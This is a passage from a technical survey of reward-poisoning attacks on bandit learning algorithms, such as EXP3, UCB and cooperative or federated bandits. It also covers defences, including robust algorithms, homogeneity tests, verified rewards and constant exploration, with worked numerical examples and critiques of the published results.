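From 100,000 to a million rounds, the total change grew by a factor of 4.0 in the easy problem and 6.2 in the hard one. The bounds predict factors of 3.2 and 5.6. On the easy problem, the general attack did almost as well as the simpler attack, with the same total change of 14,500 at a million rounds.

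That total is more than four times the 3,330 that EXP3's guarantee allows with the best learning rate, so the learner in the experiment must have used a different rate. The figures fit one about a ninth of the best rate. A learner with a lower rate takes longer to abandon the other arm, so an attack on a well-tuned EXP3 would probably need to change the rewards much less than the table shows.

In the hard problem, EXP3 pulled the target arm in 92.4% of a million rounds under attack, compared with 0.8% without an attack. The attack changed the losses by a total of 114,000, of which about 76,000 came from raising the other arm's loss and the rest from lowering the target's. With ε = 0.4, EXP3 pulled the target in 98.1% of rounds, but the attack's formula implies that the changes to the target's losses alone would total about 270,000.

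### A version of EXP3 that expects an attack

In *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions*, Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues (2020) show that a learner with regret of order √T can't withstand this kind of attacker unless it is designed to. Their proof uses two arms with means of 1/2 and 1/2 + Δ. Whenever the learner pulls the better arm, the attacker lowers its reward by 2Δ on average, so it looks worse by Δ. The learner then pulls it at most about √T/Δ times. By letting Δ shrink slowly with T, they prove that for any ε below 1/8, an attacker with a budget of order T^(1/2+2ε) can cause regret of order T^(1−ε). If Δ is fixed, the same argument gives linear regret for a budget of order √T.

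Their own algorithm, ExpRb, adds a bonus to some rewards to make up for possible tampering. EXP3 is most vulnerable when it pulls an arm with a low probability, because dividing by that probability magnifies any change to the reward. ExpRb therefore keeps a record q for each arm of how low its probability has been. When it pulls the arm at a probability p below q, it adds

min( γ·(1 − p/q), 1 )

to the reward before dividing by p. It then lowers q to p, but by no more than a fraction 1/γ at a time. With γ = 1,000, a fall from 0.5 to 0.4998 gives a bonus of 0.4. A fall to 0.4 gives the maximum of 1, and q drops only to 0.4995, so later pulls at the same low probability get a bonus too.

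If the attacker's total budget is Φ and the learner sets γ = Φ, the regret is at most of order

√(TK·log K) + KΦ·log T

The second term is close to the best possible. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proves a regret lower bound of order √(KT) + KC for attackers with a budget of C who act after the pull.

Ma and Zhou ran their attacks on ExpRb for a million rounds with three assumed budgets, T^0.5, T^0.7 and T^0.9.

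| Learner | Assumed budget | Easy: target pulled | Easy: total change | Hard: target pulled | Hard: total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXP3 | none | 98.5% | 14,500 | 92.4% | 114,000 |
| ExpRb | 1,000 | 98.3% | 17,300 | 89.7% | 140,000 |
| ExpRb | 15,800 | 89.7% | 103,000 | 66.5% | 362,000 |
| ExpRb | 251,000 | 63.2% | 368,000 | 50.7% | 515,000 |

The attacker exceeded the assumed budget every time, so these results don't contradict ExpRb's guarantee. Ma and Zhou stress that their attacker has no fixed budget, because the total change depends on how often the learner pulls the other arm.

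They interpret the lower shares in the last rows as greater robustness, but ExpRb may simply be learning more slowly. In the easy problem, the attack reverses the order of the arms and keeps the difference between their losses at 0.5. EXP3 pulled the arm that looked worse in about 1.5% of rounds, both with and without the attack. If ExpRb behaves similarly, with the largest budget it would choose the worse arm in about a third of rounds even without an attack. The regret bound for that budget is also useless at this horizon, since KΦ·log T is nearly seven times the number of rounds.

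### Learning from experts with EXP4

EXP4 extends EXP3 to contexts. The learner uses N experts, each of which can be any rule that assigns a probability to each arm based on the visitor's context. EXP4 keeps a weight for each expert instead of each arm, mixes the experts' probabilities according to these weights, and draws an arm from the resulting distribution. Its regret compared with the best single expert is at most √(2TK·log N).

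Garcelon and colleagues prove that both versions of contextual ACE succeed against EXP4 if some expert recommends the best target arm in all but o(T) rounds. The attack makes this expert look best, so EXP4 learns to follow it. The number of non-target pulls is at most the regret bound divided by γ, the attack's margin parameter. For the non-stationary version, this limit is also divided by the target's lowest expected reward, so the number can be larger when some visitors have little interest in the target.

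EXP4 is protected if no expert ever recommends the target arm, because it then never pulls that arm, whatever rewards it receives. EXP3 lacks this protection because it is equivalent to EXP4 with one expert for each arm, so one expert always recommends the target.

In the experiments, EXP4 had ten experts. Eight recommended arms at random, one always recommended the best arm for the visitor, and one always recommended the target arm. The table shows how often EXP4 pulled the target arm in a million rounds.

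| Data | No attack | Contextual ACE | Stationary version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 9.4% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Jester | 2.9% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| MovieLens | 1.8% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

The set-up satisfies the theorem's condition by design. A real site probably wouldn't include an expert that recommends one article to everybody, and the experiments don't show how well the attack works when the experts favour the target only for some visitors.

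### How much protection a cost of order √T provides

At a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14, but constants make this difference much smaller when rewards are clicks. Suppose again that article A has a click rate of 60% and the target 20%, and the attacker erases every click on A. The table shows how many clicks the attacker has to erase. The figures for UCB use Rangi and colleagues' version and ignore noise. The figures for EXP3 are upper limits derived from its regret bound.

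| Rounds | UCB | EXP3, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| 1 million | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| 100 million | 2,200 | 50,000 |

EXP3 offers little extra protection over 100,000 rounds but could offer a lot over 100 million. Even over 100 million, the attacker would have to alter at most 0.05% of the rounds. EXP3 is therefore an obstacle for an attacker limited to a fixed number of changes, but it becomes less of an obstacle over time if the attacker's budget grows with the site's traffic.

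When nobody attacks, however, EXP3 can lose the site more clicks than UCB. In the same problem, UCB loses about 260 clicks in a million rounds, while EXP3's guarantee allows a loss of up to 1,665.

If rewards are unbounded, the gap between UCB and EXP3 is much larger, because the total change needed against UCB falls to the order of √(log T) while the minimum for EXP3 stays the same. But EXP3 may offer hardly any extra protection when the target is at the bottom of the reward range. Promoting such a target against UCB takes a total change of order T^(2/3)·(log T)^(1/3), by the same trade-off as for fake records. At a million rounds, that is about 24,000, ignoring constants, compared with 31,600 for the general attack on EXP3.

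## Attacks on learners that share their data

Bandit learners that choose among the same options can learn faster by sharing data, as when ten news sites showing the same articles pool their click records. In some groups, every learner sends its rewards to all the others. In a federated bandit, the learners send estimates to a central server, which combines them and returns the result. Either way, one learner's poisoned data affects the averages the whole group uses, so an attacker may be able to steer every learner by poisoning just one.

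### Moving every learner by poisoning one

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked CO-UCB in *Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits*. In CO-UCB, each learner shares every reward immediately and computes its UCB indices from the pooled averages and counts. (Jinhang Zuo, the lead author, is not the Zuo who found the near-optimal attack on a single UCB learner.) With M learners, the group's total regret is of order K·log T, compared with MK·log T if each learned alone.

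The attacker sees every learner's rewards but alters only those of one learner, which can be any member of the group. When that learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker lowers the reward until the arm's pooled average is at least 2β + Δ_0 below the target's, the same limit that Jun and colleagues used against UCB. Because all the learners have the same record and pull the same arm, this one change must also offset the unaltered rewards that the others have just shared.

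Suppose ten learners share the earlier problem with arms A and B, whose means are 0.6 and 0.2, with σ = 0.1 and a margin of 0.1. The group pulls A as often as the single UCB learner did, about 104 times in 100,000 rounds, so the total change to the rewards is again about 52, but the attacker now controls nearly a million pulls instead of 100,000. The poisoned learner makes only about ten of the pulls of A, so the attacker has to lower each of those rewards by about 5 instead of 0.5.

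Changes of that size are impossible when rewards are clicks. If A's click rate is 60% and the attacker erases every click on A at one of ten sites, the pooled rate is still 54%. The attacker would have to control seven of the ten sites to bring it below B's 20% without changing B's rewards. The attack on a single learner therefore requires rewards that are unbounded or at least have a very wide range.

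Zuo and colleagues prove that the attacker's total change to the rewards is of order K·log T, regardless of the number of learners. In simulations with 20 learners, 20 arms and 100,000 rounds, poisoning one learner worked almost as well as poisoning all 20, with nearly the same total change. In their plots, the average change per round falls towards 0. The theorem's guarantee is much weaker at this horizon. With the experiment's settings and mean rewards spread evenly between 0 and 5, its bound on the total change is about 110,000, or more than 1 per round.

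The attack also works on UCB-TCOM, whose learners share data only at the end of each phase. In DPE2, a leader explores and the followers pull whichever arm the leader considers best, so the attacker has to poison the leader's rewards.

### Learners with different arms

If the learners have different arms, steering even one of them to a target arm can require changing the rewards by a total that grows linearly with the number of rounds, T. Suppose one learner can pull A, B or C, another can pull only A or B, and the attacker wants the first to pull C, the worst arm. The second learner pulls A or B in every round and shares its rewards with the first, so over 100,000 rounds at least one of these arms collects 50,000 or more genuine rewards. To keep that arm's average below C's, the attacker must either offset those rewards or raise C's rewards in nearly every round.

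Zuo and colleagues therefore give the attacker a different goal, which is to make as many learners as possible suffer linear regret. The attacker only has to push each of these learners away from the best arm it has. Here is an example with three learners:

| Learner | Arms and means | Pulls without an attack | Pulls under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (0.8), B (0.6) | A | B |
| 2 | A (0.8), C (0.4) | A | C |
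| 3 | B (0.6), D (0.2) | B | B |

The attacker lowers the reward only when learner 2 pulls A. The attack rule keeps A's pooled average below the average of every arm the attacker leaves alone, so with a margin of 0.1, A's pooled average must fall to 0.1. With σ = 0.1 and no noise in the averages, the group pulls A about 12 times in 100,000 rounds, and the attacker changes rewards by a total of about 8. Learners 1 and 2 together lose about 60,000 in expected reward.

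The attack fails on learner 3 because learner 1 now pulls B in almost every round. To push learner 3 to D, the attacker would have to lower B's average from 0.6 to below 0.2 over nearly 100,000 genuine rewards, which takes a total change of more than 40,000. The paper defines two learners as in conflict if removing both of their best arms leaves either of them with no arm.

The attacker chooses whom to mislead and whom to poison in three steps.

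1. It groups the learners by their best arm.
2. It goes through the groups from largest to smallest and adds each group's best arm to a list of arms to lower. It skips a group if adding its arm would leave any chosen learner without an arm outside the list.
3. For each arm on the list, it poisons one learner from that arm's group, the one whose best remaining arm is worst.

In the example, the third step selects learner 2, because C is worse than B. Learner 1 stops pulling A once A's index falls below B's, while learner 2 keeps pulling A until A's index falls below C's. If the attacker poisoned learner 1 instead, learner 2's genuine rewards would keep restoring A's average.

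The attacker changes rewards by a total of order log T for each arm on the list, however many learners the attack affects. Zuo and colleagues also claim that the second step always finds at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible number of learners, but this is not true in general. Suppose two learners can pull C or a worse arm, D, and ten others can each pull C or a better arm of their own. The method starts with the pair and puts C on the list. It must then skip the other ten, because each would have no arm left off the list. An attacker who left C alone could mislead all ten.

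An attacker who doesn't know how the arms rank can first raise the rewards of rarely pulled arms until the learners have tried every arm often enough. It then cancels these changes and starts the attack. With 20 arms, a smallest gap of 0.1 and a 10% error probability, the first step takes about 1,200 observations per arm. The attacker has to know the smallest gap in advance.

In the experiments, each of 20 learners had five of 20 arms. Over 100,000 rounds, the attack caused linear regret with or without prior knowledge of the ranking, and the average attack cost per round again approached 0. When the attacker didn't select which learners to target, regret was still linear but lower, because the attack affected fewer learners.

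### Altered rewards and false reports

The learners in these attacks are all honest. An outsider changes a reward before a learner records it, and the learner unknowingly shares the poisoned record. A dishonest learner can also report pulls it never made and send different figures to different learners. Researchers call such learners Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for participants that may behave in any way.

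An outside attacker may corrupt every learner's data and leave the group with no clean data, so defences against outsiders usually assume a limit C on the total corruption. *Multi-Agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Ghaffari, Wang and colleagues, 2024) limits the extra regret to the order of (L/L_min)·C, where L is the number of learners and L_min is the smallest number that share any one arm. If the least-shared arm is available to only two of 20 learners, L/L_min is 10.

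*Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents* (Mitra, Adibi and colleagues, 2022) notes that no learner can guarantee sublinear regret if an outsider's corruption grows in proportion to T. Dishonest members of a group can corrupt the data they share without limit, but the honest members still collect genuine rewards in every round and can achieve sublinear regret when fewer than half of the members are dishonest.

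### Filtering false estimates

*Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zhu, Koppel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method in which each learner sends its neighbours its average reward and number of pulls for each arm. Each learner is given an upper bound, f, on the number of its neighbours that are dishonest. For each arm, it ignores neighbours that report far fewer pulls than it has made, discards the f highest and f lowest of the remaining averages, and averages the rest with its own.

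Suppose f = 1 and a learner's own average for an arm is 0.50. Three honest neighbours report 0.47, 0.51 and 0.52, and a dishonest one reports 0.10. The learner discards 0.10 and 0.52, which leaves an estimate of 0.49. A false report can pass the filter only if it lies between honest ones, where it does little harm. The learners share their raw averages instead of these filtered estimates so that small errors from false reports that pass the filter don't build up from round to round.

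*Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen, 2025) uses similar trimming in an algorithm called DeMABAR, whose learners exchange data only between increasingly long epochs. Each learner trims its own data along with its neighbours', while Zhu and colleagues' learners always keep their own. DeMABAR can therefore also protect a learner whose rewards an outsider has altered. If the outsider attacks no more of each learner's neighbours than the filter allows for, the regret bound doesn't depend on C. Otherwise, the bound gains a term proportional to C divided by the size of the smallest neighbourhood.

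In the server-based method of Mitra and colleagues, every member reports an estimate of the shared weights in a linear bandit. The server combines the resulting predictions robustly, widens its confidence intervals to allow for false reports that look like noise, and then eliminates clearly inferior arms. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Linear Bandits* (Jadbabaie, Li and colleagues, 2022), the server takes the geometric median of the reports, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them.

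In the table, α is the share of dishonest members (or neighbours) that the method allows for, v is the size of a learner's neighbourhood, M is the number of members and d is the number of features. The last two regret bounds omit logarithmic factors.

| Method | Dishonest members tolerated | Order of the regret bound | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | f neighbours of each learner | log T | Every round |
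| Hu and colleagues | Fewer than half of each learner's neighbours | (log T)²/((1 − 2α)·v) | About log T times |
| Mitra and colleagues | Fewer than half of the group | (α + 1/√M)·√(dT) | Once per phase |
| Jadbabaie and colleagues | Fewer than half of the group | T^(3/4) | About √T times |

Zhu and colleagues prove that an honest learner's regret never exceeds the usual bound for a UCB learner working alone. The group's total is strictly below the corresponding bound if everyone has at least 3f + 1 neighbours. However, even with very many neighbours, the main term can't fall below a quarter of the single-learner bound.

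DeMABAR's bound keeps shrinking as neighbourhoods grow, but it contains an extra factor of log T. At 50,000 rounds with α = 0.2, and ignoring constants, the bound falls below that of a learner working alone only once the neighbourhood has about 18 members. The method's larger benefit is reduced communication, since each learner broadcasts on the order of 11 times instead of 50,000.

In a group of 100 linear bandit learners, 10% of them dishonest, each honest learner can have a regret bound about a fifth as large as it would have learning alone. Adding more members while keeping the dishonest fraction α at 10% could at most halve this bound, because the term that depends on α would remain. Mitra and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this term.

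### Experiments with dishonest members

Zhu and colleagues tested five learners, one of them dishonest, on four arms with click rates of 50%, 45%, 40% and 30%. The dishonest learner reported 40% for the best arm and 50% for the second best, which reversed their order. Over 10,000 rounds, the honest learners still had lower regret than UCB learners working alone, although many had fewer than the four neighbours that the theorem requires.

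In a group of ten learners with two dishonest members and links that changed over time, cooperating sometimes did worse than learning alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this reflects a gap between theory and practice, but their theorem compares the group's regret with an upper bound for UCB, and UCB's actual regret can be well below that bound.

Hu and colleagues found that DeMABAR did best under two kinds of false report, but a learner that ignored its neighbours did about as well. They attribute this to the small network, which fits the calculation above. They also tested an outsider that altered the rewards of three of ten learners, or of all ten, over 50,000 rounds. DeMABAR again did best, while Zhu and colleagues' algorithm had almost linear regret.

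The description of the outsider tests can't be quite right. The attacker changes a reward only when it equals 1, but the rewards have means below 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so a reward would practically never equal 1. With the printed constants, DeMABAR would also pull all arms equally for at least the first 17,000 rounds of the three-learner test. The experiments probably used different rewards and smaller constants.

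### False recommendations and hidden actions

Some groups of learners share arm recommendations instead of reward estimates. Each honest learner explores its own share of the arms, plus any arms that others recommend. A dishonest learner can make the others waste pulls by recommending bad arms. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* (2022) reports that, without a defence, a single dishonest learner can cancel the benefit of cooperation.

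*Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) introduced a defence in which a learner blocks any member whose recommended arm later performs badly. When all members can communicate with each other, each dishonest member can then keep only a bounded number of bad arms in circulation. With K arms, n honest learners and m dishonest members, an honest learner effectively faces on the order of m + K/n arms. Ignoring constants, that is about seven arms instead of 100 when K = 100, n = 20 and m = 2.

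*Decentralized Blockchain-based Robust Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2024) relies on validators who use digital signatures to reach agreement. Participants see their rewards only once the coordination is secure enough. The regret bound is consistent with the bound for a group with no malicious participants.

None of these defences helps if a compromised member sends no false data but secretly changes its actions. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a team that plans a joint action and sees only the resulting reward and state. An unknown group of members can replace their own parts of the plan, much as Liu and Lai's attacker swaps arms. The rewards are genuine, so there are no false messages to filter out.

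In a bandit, which is a problem with one state and one step, the learner's regret under the actual attack is of order √(AN) over N rounds, up to logarithmic factors, where A is the number of joint actions. A grows quickly with the size of the team. Ten members with three options each have 59,049 joint actions, so the bound is of little use before about 59,000 rounds.

Sun and Wang also measure how badly the team's chosen plan would perform under the worst possible attack. By this measure, regret can grow linearly even if the team loses nothing during learning. A compromised member could behave harmlessly for the whole run, and the team could not detect that its plan depends on that member.

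## Detecting poisoned rewards and limiting the damage

Liu and Shroff conclude that an attacker can take control of any learner with logarithmic regret, yet MOUCB, ExpRb and other robust learners have regret guarantees that hold under attack. Both results can be true because they rest on different assumptions about when the attacker acts and how much it can change the rewards. Besides using a robust algorithm, a learner can test its records for tampering, obtain some rewards it can trust, or keep exploring at a constant rate.

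### Acting before or after the pull

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) designed their robust learner for a weak attacker, who must choose how to change every arm's reward in each round before seeing which arm the learner pulls. Suppose a learner pulls arm A at random in 1% of 100,000 rounds, and the attacker wants to lower A's rewards by 0.5. An attacker who sees each pull first changes about 1,000 rewards, by a total of about 500. The weak attacker has to lower A's reward in every round, for a total of 50,000. This difference disappears if the attacker can predict the learner's choices, as with UCB.

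The timing matters even more for learners like EXP3, which divide each observed reward by the probability of pulling that arm. Di and Gu (2026) explain why in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*. If an arm's probability is 1%, a weak attacker who changes its reward by 1 shifts the learner's estimate by only 1 on average, because the learner pulls another arm 99 times out of 100. A strong attacker waits until the learner pulls the arm, so the same change shifts the estimate by 100.

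### The budget that defeats a low-regret learner

Timing alone doesn't settle the question, since ExpRb and MOUCB face attackers who act after the pull. The answer also depends on the attacker's budget. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, prove that if a learner's regret without an attack is at most R on every problem with d features, a strong attacker with a budget of order R/d can cause linear regret.

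Their proof uses two problems that look the same to the learner. Here it is with 11 independent arms, a million rounds and R = 5,000:

1. In the original problem, one arm always pays 1/4 and the other ten pay 1/8. Each pull of an inferior arm loses 1/8, so the learner makes at most 40,000 such pulls on average. At least one of the ten arms, say B, gets at most 4,000 of them on average. With probability at least 1/2, the learner therefore pulls B fewer than 8,000 times.
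2. In the altered problem, B pays 3/8 and is the best arm. Whenever the learner pulls B, the attacker lowers the reward to 1/8. A budget of 2,000 covers 8,000 pulls.
3. Until the budget runs out, the learner sees the same rewards in both problems and makes the same choices. With probability at least 1/2, it never pulls B often enough to exhaust the budget, and it loses at least 124,000 in total.

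The proof uses the learner's regret only on the original problem. If that regret is logarithmic, a logarithmic budget is enough, as it is for the oracle attack. A weak attacker who couldn't predict the learner's random choices would have to lower B's reward in all million rounds, for a total reduction of 250,000.

When the learner doesn't know how much the attacker can change, the effect of the attacker's budget on regret depends on whether the attacker commits before the pull. The table gives the order of the best regret bounds that He and colleagues report, without logarithmic factors. For the attacker who commits before the pull, C is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm, whether or not the learner pulls that arm.

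| Attacker | Learner knows C | Learner doesn't know C |
|---|---|---|
| Commits before the pull | d√T + dC | d√T + dC |
| Acts after the pull | d√T + dC | d√T if C is at most √T, otherwise linear |

The last entry applies to learners with near-optimal regret when nobody attacks. A learner with higher regret in that case, for example of order T^0.75, can withstand a larger attack.

Robust learners are designed to make this trade. He and colleagues' CW-OFUL resembles LinUCB but gives less weight to rewards from arms whose value was very uncertain when pulled, so a few false rewards can't shift the estimates far. Withstanding a larger budget requires reducing these weights further, which raises the regret bound even without an attack. For ten features and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is 10,000 for a budget of zero, 20,000 for a budget of 1,000 and 110,000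 for a budget of 10,000. For a budget of 100,000, the bound exceeds the number of rounds and is useless. Di and Gu achieve regret of order √(dT·log K) + dC when an opponent also chooses new weights linking features to rewards in every round, again for a known budget. For plain bandits, *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, a 2025 conference paper, gives algorithms for both known and unknown budgets.

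### Testing whether an arm's rewards agree

A learner that can't limit the attacker's budget may still be able to notice the attack. In their 2024 paper on stealthy attacks, Wang and colleagues propose a test of homogeneity, which asks whether all the rewards from an arm could have come from one distribution. After each pull of arm i, the learner computes the interval

m_i(t) ± β(N_i(t))

where m_i(t) is the arm's average so far and β is the confidence width that ACE uses. The learner raises an alarm as soon as the intervals for some arm, over all rounds so far, have no point in common. This happens when the highest lower end exceeds the lowest upper end.

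Without an attack, all the intervals contain their arms' true means with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case, the intervals for each arm share at least its true mean, so the probability of a false alarm during the whole run is at most δ.

With σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a learner using this test would raise an alarm in round 3 of the earlier hand-worked attack on UCB. Arm A's first reward was 0.57, which gives an interval from 0.26 to 0.88. The attacker then changed A's second reward to −1.58, which lowered A's average to about −0.50, with an interval from −0.76 to −0.25. The two intervals don't overlap, which triggers the alarm.

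Other attacks take longer to detect. ACE lowers A's rewards by about 1.02 at first but by only 0.46 after a hundred pulls, so A's average reward rises, and the test would detect the attack by then. In the earlier example of swapped arms, the test would raise an alarm at A's fourth pull.

Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on what an attacker can achieve against UCB without setting off the alarm. Let r₁ be the first reward of the first arm pulled, and let

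x = r₁ − μ_target − β(1)

If x is positive and the test never raises an alarm, then with probability at least 1 − 1/T³ the learner pulls the target arm at most

max( 3C/x, 81σ²·log T/x², (π²K/3δ)^(2/5) )

times, where C is the attack cost. The first reward sets a floor under the arm's later averages. If A's first reward is 0.6, its average can't settle below about 0.29 without an alarm, which is still above the target's mean of 0.2. An attacker who spends 52, the total for the oracle attack, then gets the target arm at most about 1,800 of 100,000 pulls. Getting it 99% of the pulls without an alarm would take at least 2,900, and that amount grows in proportion to T.

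The protection depends on luck, the noise and the gap between the arms' means. With two arms and δ = 0.05, A's first reward, r₁, must exceed the target's mean by more than 3.1σ. If rewards are normally distributed, this happens about 81% of the time. In a long enough run, the learner would therefore detect an attack that almost always succeeds with a probability of at least about 81%. For a probability of 95%, the means must be about 4.8σ apart.

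When the first reward is too low, the test does not guarantee protection. Wang and colleagues construct an attack that stays within the test's limits and show that it can succeed against both UCB and epsilon-greedy in the cases their impossibility results do not cover. They also construct learners that choose so randomly that an undetected attack almost always succeeds. For learners with limited randomness, success again depends on the problem and the first reward.

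The paper's simulations confirm that the test easily detects earlier attacks on UCB and epsilon-greedy, but its claim that the test can easily protect most existing bandit algorithms is too strong. For clicks, β(1) is about 1.6 with two articles. A click can exceed the target's mean by at most 1, so x is never positive and the theorem never applies.

The theorem for epsilon-greedy also limits the target's pulls to order log T plus a term proportional to the attack cost, but one of its constants grows exponentially as the gap narrows. With an exploration probability of 6/t and the usual σ = 0.1, this constant is about 60 if the first reward is 1 above the target's mean. If the first reward is 0.4 above, the constant exceeds 10^90, which makes the bound meaningless at any realistic horizon.

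The test compares an arm's rewards only with each other, so it can detect inconsistencies among them but cannot confirm that they are genuine. Wang and colleagues assume that no one can control the first reward. If an attacker may have altered it, the learner needs a trustworthy reward from another source for comparison.

Wang and colleagues don't study what the learner should do after an alarm, but they mention restarting the reward estimates as one option. A restart would discard the poisoned records but wouldn't remove the attacker.

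### Paying for verified rewards

Rangi and colleagues let the learner obtain a genuine reward in any round it chooses, for example through a secure channel or an audit. The attacker can't alter these verified rewards but can change all the others without limit. Since verification takes substantial resources, the question is how many rewards the learner must verify.

When the gaps between the arms' mean rewards are fixed, the learner needs to verify on the order of log T rewards. Rangi and colleagues' simplest method, Secure-ETC, is a version of explore-then-commit, in which a learner tries every arm equally often and then stays with the best one. If the learner verifies every reward while exploring and ignores all rewards afterwards, the attacker can't influence its choice.

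The number of verifications depends heavily on the gap. Suppose a site with 100,000 visitors compares two articles and stops exploring once their average click rates differ by more than two confidence widths of √(log T/N), where N is the number of times it has shown each article. If the observed rates equal the true ones:

| Click rates | Verified rewards needed | Share of visitors |
|---|---|---|
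| 60% and 20% | 576 | 0.6% |
| 10% and 6% | 57,600 | 58% |
| 8% and 6% | 230,000 | More than the whole run |

As the last row illustrates, Secure-ETC may never finish exploring, a drawback that Rangi and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore also propose Secure-UCB, which chooses arms much as UCB does. It restores logarithmic regret under any attack and also needs an expected number of verifications of order log T.

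If the attacker has an unlimited budget, no learner can restore logarithmic regret unless the number of rewards it verifies grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. Such an attacker can make every unverified reward worthless, so the verified rewards must supply all the evidence that a low-regret learner needs about inferior arms.

Rangi and colleagues prove that if the learner can verify at most B rewards, and B grows more slowly than T, it can't fully recover from an attacker with an unlimited budget. This is consistent with the logarithmic result, which holds for fixed gaps. With B verified rewards, a learner can't reliably distinguish arms whose means differ by less than about 1/√B, and choosing the wrong one in every round loses about T/√B. For a million rounds and 10,000 verifications, that loss is about 10,000. When all rewards are genuine, the regret is of order √T,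 or 1,000.

Rangi and colleagues' algorithm Secure-BARBAR can verify up to B rewards over T rounds. Against weak attackers, who must corrupt rewards before seeing the learner's pulls, it limits regret to the order of min(C, T/√B), up to logarithmic factors, where C is the attacker's budget. If T/√B is 10,000, an attacker with a budget of 100,000 could cause regret of order 10,000 instead of 100,000. Rangi and colleagues left open whether a limited number of verifications can give similar protection against attackers who see the pulls first.

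### Exploring at a constant rate

Zuo considers a learner that has no verified rewards and doesn't know the attacker's budget. Because low regret is then impossible against a strong attacker, Zuo uses a weaker goal, the competitive ratio. A learner achieves a ratio of 1 − ε if

total reward ≥ (1 − ε)·(reward from always pulling the best arm) − o(T)

where both totals use the arms' true means. With ε = 0.1, the learner may lose a tenth of the possible reward forever, so its regret can be linear even when nobody attacks. Zuo also shows that for any learner there is an attack of sublinear cost that keeps the ratio below 1 by some fixed amount.

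Zuo gives two algorithms that get as close to 1 as desired. In the **smoothed myopic response**, the learner pulls the arm with the highest average most of the time and each other arm with a constant probability ρ = ε/K. This is epsilon-greedy with a fixed exploration rate, the rule MSN used. Because the learner keeps pulling every arm, an attacker with a limited budget eventually exhausts it, and genuine rewards then correct the averages. The correction takes on the order of C/(ρ·gap) rounds.

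In the **quantal response**, which Zuo takes from behavioural economics, the learner pulls arm a with probability proportional to

exp(λ·m_a / m_best), where λ = 2·(ln K)/ε

Here m_best is the highest average. Arms that look almost as good as the best get many pulls, and arms that look much worse get very few.

Both guarantees hold with probability at least 1 − 1/T for sufficiently large T. They require that clean and poisoned rewards stay between 0 and 1 and that the attacker's total budget grow more slowly than T.

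Zuo tested both algorithms for 100,000 rounds on two arms with click rates of 50% and 20%. The attacker erased the first 1,000 clicks on the better arm. The table shows how the smoothed myopic response should behave in this problem if we ignore noise.

| ρ | Attacker's budget runs out | Learner returns to the better arm | Share of best possible reward afterwards | Share over 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
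| 0.01 | Round 200,000 | Round 333,000 | 99.4% | 41% |
| 0.05 | Round 40,000 | Round 67,000 | 97% | 61% |
| 0.2 | Round 10,000 | Round 17,000 | 88% | 82% |

Zuo reports the same trade-off in the simulations, where more exploration finds the better arm sooner but loses more reward later. For a target ratio of 0.9, the algorithm sets ρ to 0.05. By the same calculation, the total reward takes about 510,000 rounds to reach 90% of the best possible.

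The quantal response can take far longer to exhaust the attacker's budget. With two arms and ε = 0.1, λ is about 14. While the attacker keeps the better arm's average at 0, the learner pulls that arm about once in a million rounds, so exhausting a budget of 1,000 would take about 2 billion rounds. A smaller λ exhausts the budget sooner but increases the later loss.

Both guarantees hold only if the attacker's budget is limited. With ρ = 0.05, an attacker who could continue changing about 1.5% of all rewards would keep the learner on the worse arm for the whole run.
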